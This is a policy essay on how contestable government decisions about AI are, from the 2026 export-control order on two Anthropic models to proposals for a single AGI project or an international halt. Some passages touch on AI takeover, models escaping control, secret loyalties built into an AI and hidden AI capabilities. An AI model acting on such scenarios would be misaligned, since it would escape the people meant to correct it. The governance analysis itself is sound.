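On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government suspected that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Access ended for everyone, including Americans. The department allowed a partial release on 26 June, and on 30 June it withdrew the order on conditions it had agreed with Anthropic.

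An export order can shut Americans out of an AI model because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even if the person is in the United States. An online service has customers all over the world, and many of its American business customers employ foreign citizens. A developer that can't quickly verify every user's nationality can be sure of complying only by switching the model off for everyone.

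The government has a good case for acting first in such a situation. Two weeks without a model is an inconvenience for most customers, and the government can restore access, but it can't undo an attack that somebody carries out with the model in the meantime. Anthropic and its customers also had weighty interests at stake. The people who lose a leading model include those who use it to find and fix software flaws, and a mistaken suspicion harms them as much as a correct one. Somebody independent should check the suspicion, at least afterwards.

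American law makes such a check difficult. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to consult the public on new rules and the chapter on judicial review. Civil penalties are an exception, and the Commerce Department must offer a hearing before it imposes one. So although Lin found that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily, Anthropic could not have obtained the same finding against the Commerce Department over an export-control decision.

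A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution, for example because it punishes speech or denies due process. It can also argue that the department did something Congress never authorised. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit heard a claim of this second type even though an earlier export law was meant to keep such cases out of court. Anthropic might have had a similar claim, since the department had advised for years that letting a customer run software over the internet is not the same as exporting it, but no court got to consider the argument.

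The department's rules also let anyone directly harmed by one of its administrative decisions appeal to an under secretary of the same department within 45 days. The decision stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. The appeal may correct a clerical error, but it isn't independent of the department.

### Which decision was more contestable?

| Element | Pentagon exclusion | Export-control order |
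|---|---|---|
| Notice | A threat on 24 February, then a public announcement before any formal finding | The law required no public notice or consultation |
| Reasons and evidence | A four-page memorandum, which Anthropic saw only after suing | No duty to defend the evidence in an ordinary court review |
| Standing | Anthropic could sue; others could file briefs | Anthropic could bring a few kinds of claim; customers' standing was doubtful |
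| Independent forum | Two courts | A court for those few claims, otherwise the department itself |
| Remedy | One designation set aside, one upheld | Withdrawal on negotiated conditions |
| Timeliness | Interim relief in 17 days, judgments after about six months | Over in 18 days |
| Protection from retaliation | One court found retaliation and stopped part of it | Only the constitutional claims |

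Anthropic had far stronger rights against the Pentagon. It forced the government to produce its evidence, which was weak, and the government dropped its most alarming claim after Anthropic's engineers explained how the models work. Anthropic also won a public judgment that other suppliers can cite. The government obeyed the injunction even though it was at war, a reassuring sign that court orders can restrain a powerful executive.

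Anthropic is still excluded from Pentagon work, but it got everything affected by the export-control order switched back on in June without going to court. That better result does not make the export-control order the more contestable decision, because it depended on what Anthropic could offer. Government agencies had wanted to use its Mythos model since at least April, and the company had lawyers, technical staff and access to senior officials. A start-up with the same legal rights but none of these advantages might have waited much longer. The settlement also produced no ruling on whether the suspicion was sound or the order lawful, so the next developer to receive such an order will have no ruling to rely on.

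Courts can be as fast as negotiation. Lin issued her preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, while the whole export dispute lasted 18 days. The final judgments took much longer, and the delay favoured the government. On 5 March the Pentagon had told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. That period would have ended on 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

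Customers had no part in either decision. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 in June could not see the evidence, put its own case to the department or join the talks. It could switch to another developer's model if it had prepared for that. Otherwise it had to trust Anthropic to represent it, although a company in that position may accept conditions its customers dislike so that it can resume business. The people whom Anthropic's two limits were meant to protect, such as Americans who don't want their government to monitor them with AI, had even less access to the negotiations. They depended on a company's contract for protection that many of them would prefer to have in law.

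### The European Union's powers

European law gives developers more rights on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model directly or through experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

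These are product-safety powers, and the Act leaves military and national security uses to the member states. The Commission would therefore have no authority over a European defence ministry in a dispute with its AI supplier. The powers much more closely resemble the American export order, since the Commission could also take a model off the market because it considered the risks too great.

The developer has a right to know the exact grounds for such a measure and how to challenge it. It normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case, the Commission can skip this step, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Act also allows an arrangement similar to the June settlement, in which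 a developer offers commitments to reduce a risk and the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision.

Developers can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court within about two months, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Suing doesn't suspend the decision, but the court can suspend it if the developer shows a serious case and urgent, irreparable harm.

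Unlike the US Commerce Department, the Commission would have to defend its reasoning in an ordinary court case. It is uncertain how closely the judges would examine a technical finding about a model. They often give the Commission some latitude on complex assessments, much as the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon. Four months is also too short for a full case about the new powers to have gone through the courts.

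Customers in the EU would be only slightly better off than those in the United States. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office. But if the Commission took the model away, they could sue only if the decision concerned them directly and individually. EU courts interpret "individually" so narrowly that being one of thousands of affected customers is not enough.

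## Can urgent or secret decisions stay open to challenge?

Officials who want to act before anyone can object usually say that there is no time or that the evidence is secret. The Pentagon cited urgency when it excluded Anthropic in March 2026, and intelligence agencies routinely cite secrecy. These are separate problems, even when a single decision raises both. There may be no time to review an urgent decision beforehand, but it is no harder to explain than any other. Secrecy conflicts with giving reasons and evidence, even when a judge has months to study the file. So an official who withholds evidence because the decision was urgent, or puts off a review because the evidence is secret, needs a further argument.

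### When is it worth waiting for a review?

Suppose an agency wants to order an AI model off the market, and a review would take T days. The probability that the order is wrong is p. A wrong order does damage E on each day it is in force, plus damage R that nobody can reverse. If the order is right, each day of delay costs D. Reviewing first prevents the damage from a wrong order but delays a right one, so it is better when

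p(TE + R) > (1 − p)TD

The left side is the expected loss from acting first, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this, with p = 0.2, E = 1 and D = 5.

| Length of review (T) | Irreversible loss (R) | Loss from acting first | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 2.8 | 56 | Act first |
| 14 days | 100 | 22.8 | 56 | Act first |
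| 14 days | 300 | 62.8 | 56 | Review first |
| 1 day | 100 | 20.2 | 4 | Review first |

If the agency can fully reverse its mistakes, the length of the review doesn't affect the comparison. With these numbers, acting first is then better unless the order has more than a five-in-six chance of being wrong. If a mistake causes an irreversible loss, the length matters a great deal. A loss of 100 easily justifies waiting a day but not two weeks, so an agency that has no time for a full review may still have time for a short one.

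The official who wants to act usually supplies the estimates, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. When R is 300, an official who puts the chance of error, p, at 18% instead of 20% will conclude that acting first is better. Someone else should therefore check the estimates, particularly p, since few people are good at judging how likely they are to be wrong.

The model also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they catch only half of the wrong orders, waiting prevents only half of the irreversible loss. In the 300 case, the expected benefit of reviewing first falls from 62.8 to 32.8, and acting first becomes the better choice. The model leaves out precedent too. An agency that skips one review will find it easier to skip the next, and a published ruling can guide later decisions.

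Delay can do irreversible damage too. If there is a 1% chance each day of an attack that would cause a loss of 500, the average loss is 5 a day, which is the value of D in the table. But on most days nothing would happen, and the whole loss would fall on the day of the attack. Officials who expect to be blamed for that day will tend to act rather than wait.

Some choices about AI are hard to reverse even though they don't look like emergencies. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that governance often arrives after design decisions have already had wide effects that later legal controls can hardly undo. Their argument is mostly conceptual, but publishing an AI model's weights is a clear example. A developer that wants to publish seldom loses much by waiting two weeks, so prior review is preferable here under the governance model.

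### Acting first, then reviewing

Agencies can reverse many urgent orders, at least in part, so they will often be right to act before a review. For the people affected, the main questions are how soon the review follows and what happens if it doesn't.

Urgent decisions can be made to lapse unless someone acts to keep them in force. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires after 14 days at most unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. In Britain, a minister can issue an urgent warrant to intercept communications, but it lapses unless a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge who reviews such warrants, approves it by the end of the third working day after it was issued.

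Without a consequence of this kind, an agency can ignore a deadline. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit found that the State Department should have shown the People's Mojahedin of Iran, an exile group, the unclassified evidence for keeping it on the American terrorist list. The court told the department to reconsider, but two years later the department had still not decided. In June 2012 the court said it would cancel the designation itself if the department did not decide within four months. The department removed the group from the list that September. The group had also lobbied hard for its removal, so the deadline may not fully explain the decision.

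Automatic expiry applies the same principle to decisions that last longer. It works badly when renewal is easy. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than 40 times. Expiry works better when renewal requires a vote. In 2015, several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act lapsed while the Senate argued about them. Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They lapsed again in 2020, and Congress could not agree to renew them.

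Another option is to make each renewal harder than the last. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and every later one needs 60%. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer, proposed a steeper version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), in which the required majority rises to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. The drawback is that just over a fifth of the legislature can eventually block a renewal even if the danger continues. Governments can also avoid the rule by using other laws. During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa's government relied on a separate disaster law that let a minister extend special powers by a month at a time, and it kept those powers until April 2022.

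If an agency had to compensate the victims of its mistakes, it would have a reason to estimate the chance of error honestly. A company that asks an American federal court for a preliminary injunction must normally put up money to cover the other side's losses if the court later finds the injunction was wrong, but the federal government is exempt from this requirement.

Companies in Europe can claim damages from the EU for unlawful decisions, but they rarely get much. The European Commission blocked Schneider Electric's merger with Legrand in 2001, and a court found the next year that the Commission had denied Schneider a proper chance to defend itself. Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion and received a tiny fraction of it. The courts were reluctant to let fear of lawsuits stop the Commission from enforcing the law. The same worry applies to AI, where an agency that hesitates to remove a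 dangerous model could do more harm than one that wrongly removes a safe one.

### Kadi and the al-Qaida sanctions list

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaida. Countries must freeze the assets of anyone on the list, and the EU froze his. Nobody showed him the evidence, and he could not challenge the listing at the UN himself.

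In *Kadi* (2008) the EU's Court of Justice held that European judges must review such a freeze even when it carries out a Security Council decision. It cancelled the EU regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had not told him the grounds, so he could not defend himself. But it kept his assets frozen for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The Commission sent him a short summary of reasons, considered his reply and listed him again. He won again in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the result in 2013. It held that at least one of the stated reasons must have a solid factual basis, and that judges will ignore evidence the authorities refuse to show them.

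Kadi won the judgment but stayed on the list for another four years. Critics worried more about the judgment's effect on the UN. Gráinne de Búrca, in *The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order After Kadi* (2010), objected that the court had relied on the EU's own constitutional principles and paid little attention to international law. If every region's courts did that, countries could pick which Security Council decisions to obey. The defence of the judgment is that the Security Council offered no fair procedure of its own, and that pressure from courts helped to produce one.

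In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to hear requests for removal from the list. Listed people can apply without any government's help. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who then held the post, describes the process in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024). The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, which took six months in recent cases, then spends at least two months questioning the applicant and hearing the reply, usually in person. The Ombudsperson then reports to the committee on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove somebody has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee rejects it or a member refers it to the Security Council. One hostile government therefore can't block a removal just by withholding its consent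 in the committee.

Kadi came off the UN list by this route in October 2012. By March 2025 the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions, and the committee had decided 105 of them, granting 72 (69%) and refusing 33, according to Malanjum's *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (2025).

The rate has fallen a lot, though. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) reported 57 removals in the first 74 cases, or 77%. In the 31 cases decided between then and March 2025, applicants won 15, or 48%. Governments listed many people hastily after the attacks of September 2001, so the weakest listings may have been removed first. The totals can't confirm this, and they don't cover people who never applied. Malanjum thought many of them didn't know they could.

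The Ombudsperson can often see material that the applicant can't. By 2025 the office had 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information and one ad hoc arrangement. Governments outside those arrangements may still share secrets, but they don't have to answer. Seven governments failed to reply in the two cases completed between March and September 2024. Since June 2024, applicants have received the full report with security redactions instead of only a summary.

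The main criticism is that the office lacks independence. It depends on the UN Secretariat for its staff and money, and Malanjum wrote in 2024 that it still lacked full autonomy. In one later case he had to postpone an interview because there was no money for it. His resignation took effect in October 2025. Disputes that have nothing to do with an applicant can also affect the committee. In August 2026 the Security Council had still not agreed who would lead its committees that year, the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

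The Ombudsperson reviews only whether a listing is justified now, so someone who comes off the list after ten years gets no finding that the original decision was a mistake. The process is also slow. Yassine Chekkouri waited 14 months before he was removed in August 2024, and the sanctions stayed in force throughout.

Most people under UN sanctions can't use the Ombudsperson, because the office covers only counter-terrorism listings and most sanctions are imposed for other reasons (Biersteker and van den Herik, *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions*, 2026). For those, the Security Council relies on an office called the Focal Point, whose mandate it voted unanimously to strengthen (United Nations, *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting*, 2024).

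### The unclassified part of the file

Ralls's position in *Ralls v. CFIUS* was closer to an AI company's. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon without first asking the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which checks foreign purchases for security risks. In September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted after the court's ruling that the government normally shared nothing about its reasons for such decisions.

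The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (July 2014) held that the president had taken Ralls's property without due process. It required the government to give Ralls access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. The court had already set the same minimum for groups on the State Department's terrorist list. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) calls the *Ralls* decision the first appeals court ruling to give a company access to any of the evidence in a review of a foreign purchase.

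The ruling shows that the government can disclose part of a secret file. But the decisive evidence may be in the part that stays secret, and the government could classify more material to avoid disclosure. JD Supra calls the ruling narrow because it let Ralls rebut evidence but not challenge the final decision. The ruling also protects property that a company already owns, but most foreign buyers ask CFIUS for approval before they complete a purchase. Ralls settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the wind farms were a threat.

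An AI developer that loses the right to sell an existing model seems closer to Ralls's position than to that of a buyer still waiting for approval. The developer might be able to demand the unclassified evidence even where Congress has ruled out ordinary judicial review, as it has for export controls. The D.C. Circuit heard Ralls's constitutional claim despite a similar limit on review. No court has yet applied the ruling to an AI model, and the developer's customers would have a weaker claim to any property at stake.

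### Cleared advocates and outside advisers

If the person affected can't see the evidence, a lawyer with security clearance might see it instead. Britain introduced such lawyers, called special advocates, in 1997. They read the secret material, attend the closed hearing and argue for the excluded person. Once they have read the material, they normally can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

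Special advocates have won cases. In 2004 a British tribunal found no good reason to suspect M, a Libyan whom the government had held for 16 months without trial, and the Court of Appeal rejected the government's appeal. But an advocate may need the client to explain secret evidence. If the file places him at a meeting, only he may know that he was in hospital that day. Most of Britain's special advocates told the government in 2011 that this made closed hearings inherently unfair. The House of Lords had partly addressed the problem in 2009 by ruling that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must learn enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates. Courts have not extended that minimum to every kind of case.

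The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers secret requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Before 2015, it normally heard only from the government. A law passed that year to end bulk collection of phone records also required the court to keep a panel of at least five outside advisers eligible for security clearance. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that an appointment isn't appropriate.

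These advisers help the court and don't represent the target, but they can still affect the rules for everyone. In 2018 they argued against the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans. The court found the procedures inadequate, an appeals court largely agreed in 2019, and the FBI changed them.

The main weakness of outside advisers is that the court decides when to call them, and it seldom asks them about the facts of a single request. The court consulted no outside adviser before approving four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An outside adviser might have missed these too, because finding many of them required access to the FBI's own files. An inspector who can search those files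 is better able to find such errors, but usually too late to help the target.

### What AI laws have borrowed

The law that the Pentagon used to keep excluding Anthropic already resembles *Ralls*. In a court challenge, the company receives the unclassified record, except for privileged material, and only the judges see the classified part. The law doesn't provide for a special advocate. It does require a yearly review of each exclusion, but the agency that made the exclusion does the review, and the exclusion stays in force if the agency finds nothing to change.

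The EU's AI Act has the clearest deadline. Police who want to use live facial recognition in public need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it if they apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. But the Act sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so a slow answer could leave the system running for days. The Commission's urgent powers over general-purpose models are even looser, because the hearing has no fixed deadline.

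In November 2026, California's advisers proposed a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The cleared reviewers they proposed would assess the models rather than argue for a developer or its customers, as a special advocate would. If the legislature takes up the shutdown power, it could borrow the British rule and let an order lapse unless a judge confirms it within a few days.

The EU's AI Act and the frontier laws of California and New York include neither rising thresholds for renewal nor an AI ombudsman with access to secrets. An ombudsman could be especially useful to customers. A hospital that loses access to a model because of a security order will rarely be able to sue or get clearance, but it could ask a cleared official to check whether the order is still necessary.

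### Decisions at machine speed

Even a one-day review is too slow for some decisions. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and people could not have examined each one beforehand. A system that defends a network may have to disconnect a computer within seconds, before an attack spreads. In such cases, D in the model is so large that reviewing each decision beforehand is almost never the better choice.

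When an automated decision happens too fast to appeal, outsiders can still challenge the rule behind it. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and the halt ends before anyone could hear a trader's appeal. But the exchanges had to submit the rule to their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which invited public comments before approving it. The trigger was already public when the rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

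AI companies could likewise let outsiders comment on the rules for their automated decisions, such as how certain a detection system must be before it closes an account. If the exact threshold has to stay secret, evaluators with restricted access could comment on it instead. An automatic block could also expire after a few hours unless a person confirms it.

Reviewing the rule helps less when reviewers can't follow how the machine applies it. Rost hypothesizes that as AI systems outstrip their overseers, judging the systems' reasoning becomes harder than intervening from outside. If so, outsiders should ask for a reliable way to stop and reverse automated decisions, as well as an explanation of them. But being able to stop a decision helps little when it does its harm immediately.

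In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found several causes, including the computer's overly broad criteria for recognising that type of missile. There was time to challenge those criteria before the war, but armed forces normally keep such details secret, so only someone with clearance could have done it.

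## Do speed and security justify putting advanced AI under one project?

Officials who want to act before anyone can object usually have one urgent order in mind. Some analysts give similar reasons for a lasting arrangement in which a single authority would control the most advanced AI and nobody else could build it. They are mainly concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially any intellectual job at least as well as people, and the superintelligence that might follow. Proposals range from one national project to a treaty banning the technology entirely.

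### The case for central control

Competitors can end up skimping on safety even if none of them wants to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to the leading AI companies. Suppose two companies can each be careful or hurry. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both hurry, each gets 2. If only one hurries, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 2. A single owner would make both careful, because that gives the largest combined payoff.

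*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models such a race and finds that adding teams can increase the danger, particularly if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

Another argument is that a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. If five companies have equally good models, the technology is only as secure as the company with the worst security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that start-ups can't protect superintelligence from foreign spies and that the American government would have to take charge. He also thought a comfortable lead over China would give the project time to work on safety.

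A central authority could slow down without falling behind domestic rivals, and inspectors would have only one organisation to watch. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the most thorough proposal of this kind in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

Some supporters of a single project want it for speed rather than caution. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI before China. A project with that purpose would be under heavy pressure to hurry.

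### A halt run by two governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, wants governments to stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. They reject a joint project to build superintelligence because they think nobody, including an international body, knows how to make it safe.

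The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a permitted run could achieve after four years what once took 81 times as much computation.

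Under Article XI, a member state that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask an Executive Council to adjudicate. The Council can require more monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes. It also reviews whether each protective action was necessary and proportionate.

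At first the Council would consist of the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. The draft does not require a member to stand aside from its own case, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself or against its own air strike. Other members could complain but not outvote them, and states outside the treaty could not complain at all, although they might be the targets of a strike. Companies and researchers also have no standing under Article XI and would have to try their own country's courts. Nobody could appeal the Council's ruling.

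Some of the other safeguards are better. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Whistleblowers and their families would get protection from retaliation and offers of asylum. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve monitored training runs, so neither country would have to trust the other's inspectors.

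Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a serious argument on contestability grounds, because if nobody has superintelligence, other states keep their ordinary means of resisting an abusive Council. But the halt might last for decades, and the two governments would decide when it ended. To leave, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

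### One Western project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a narrower proposal, to merge the Western AGI projects or shut down all but one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams within it could still compete, and regulation could limit racing between separate projects without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

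It is unclear how a single project would affect the race with China. Pooling all Western chips might give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan. A merged American project could also be slow and bureaucratic. And if its founders had justified it as a way to beat China, its leaders would find it hard to stop when they most needed to.

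A single project would concentrate power in several ways. No Western rival would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, such as a secret loyalty built into the AI. People outside the project would have worse access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. The project would also be closer to the government than any of several companies could be, since those companies would all be dealing with the same president.

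Good design could reduce these risks. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and the law could ban the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But Hadshar and Davidson consider such safeguards weaker than real competition. A company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly can keep its best products to itself if the policy changes.

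Merging AI projects would probably improve information security, because there would be fewer systems to defend and more government help. But the merged project would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger would do more to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the resources to mount a serious attack.

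They conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad overall because of the concentration of power. They list seven ways this guess could be wrong:

- Only a single project may be able to achieve adequate security.
- Regulators may be unable to restrain racing between several companies.
- China may not speed up much in response.
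- Somebody may find a robust design for a single project.
- AI takeover or the spread of catastrophic weapons may be a much bigger danger than concentrated power.
- The versions of each arrangement that politicians would actually adopt may differ from the ones analysts have in mind.
- Centralisation may be inevitable.

A single project does not seem inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but two can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of one project.

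Critics reply that the analysis underrates the risk of losing control of AI. If an AI took over, it would hardly matter how evenly people had shared power beforehand. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control and causes a catastrophe. Having five independent projects instead of one would raise the chance of at least one such catastrophe from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

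The calculation exaggerates the difference if the projects use similar methods, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together. It also assumes that a lone project is as careful as each of the five. A monopoly might be less careful because no rival is looking for its mistakes, or more careful because it has extra time. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and say they have not modelled the trade-off. Somebody who thinks the risk is 50% could therefore accept most of their reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

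### Intelsat for AGI

If one project is coming anyway, several governments could own it together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models this project on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Members would agree not to carry out frontier training runs outside the project without its approval.

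The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide any ordinary question alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what principles to train it on, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

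The other founders could supply those votes only if they all agreed with the United States, which would bring the total to 67%. But companies could buy shares that carry no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, and would pass the threshold by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement that most founders agree, which the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out.

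The founders could also control the project physically. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part. Splitting the weights protects a stored model from theft by one member, but protects a running model less well, because somebody has to put the parts together to use it.

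The table compares the proposal with MIRI's draft. The last row adds the question of who could enforce a ruling against the strongest party.

| Element | MIRI's draft halt | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | States report monitored training and publish a statement on each protective action | Members vote on major decisions; no duty to inform the public |
| Reasons and evidence | The United States and China see everything; test details are secret by default | No duty to publish reasons |
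| Standing | Member states | Member states, by voting; companies can invest but not vote |
| Independent forum | None; the Council judges disputes | None; members vote on enforcement |
| Remedy | Monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force | Disabling data centres, exclusion from AI trade |
| Timeliness | Five days for a reply, no deadline for a ruling | No deadlines |
| Protection from retaliation | Protection and asylum for whistleblowers | None in the draft treaty |
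| Enforcement | Other states, which keep their ordinary power | Other founders, while the switches still work |

The original Intelsat did better on one of these elements, because its treaty let members take legal disputes to an arbitration tribunal. The AI version could easily include such a tribunal, which would settle disputes over, say, whether a country is in good standing. But the tribunal could not make a superintelligent project obey its rulings.

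Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might soon be able to disarm other countries and stop them from developing their own. The project could still hand power back, but that would be its own choice. The paper concludes that this possibility is a reason to prefer a project run by several democracies under a temporary agreement, because each government would resist a takeover by another. It considers only this scenario and does not claim that such a project would be best overall.

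The temporary agreement is a weak safeguard in the scenario it is meant for. Members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. The American company Comsat held a majority of the votes under the interim agreement of 1964, and the permanent treaty that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share of the board's votes at 40%. But the United States needed other countries to connect with its satellites, and those countries could have built their own. A government that no longer needed other countries' cooperation because of its AI would have much less reason to give up its majority.

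The switches are more promising because the other founders could use them before the project became that powerful. But they would need to recognise the danger in time, and the project's staff might be the only people who knew how capable its models were. The number of founders needed to switch it off also matters. If any one of nine could do it, and each had a 5% chance in a given year of doing so by mistake or to win a concession, the chance of at least one shutdown would be about 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). If six had to agree, mistakes would be rare, but four reluctant governments could keep a dangerous project running. According to the proposal, it is doubtful that the United States would accept the switches. The alternative it suggests is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

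### Limiting the project to one stage

Hadshar and Davidson mention another design in which the central project would only pre-train models (the expensive first stage of training) and test their safety. Private companies would then adapt the models and sell them. Customers could switch between those companies, and the companies would notice if the project's models got worse or stopped arriving.

The companies would still depend on one supplier, so they would need a right to equal access and a court that could enforce it. The limit is also hard to police. To find out whether a model can design a weapon, testers have to train it further and try to bring out its best performance, so the project would probably have the skills and equipment for the later stages too. If the project secretly turned a model into an AI researcher or a hacker, someone outside the project would have to find out and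 have the power to intervene.

Another option is to keep several projects and restrain the leading one. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. That would keep the leader's position open to challenge, and rivals with nearly equal models would be better able to help enforce a ruling. It would also create more copies of the weights that could be stolen.

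### Kokotajlo on secrecy

The people running any of these projects might want to work in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. He expects a company that develops AGI to hide it for months while using it to speed up its own research. Perhaps a few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

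If a small group developed AGI in secret, thousands of outside scientists who might have spotted a mistake would not know there was anything to examine. The group would also have enormous power that the public, the courts and most of Congress knew nothing about. Kokotajlo used to worry that openness would intensify the race, but changed his mind. He wants companies to promise not to develop AGI in secret, and governments to require public reports on what the most advanced systems can do.

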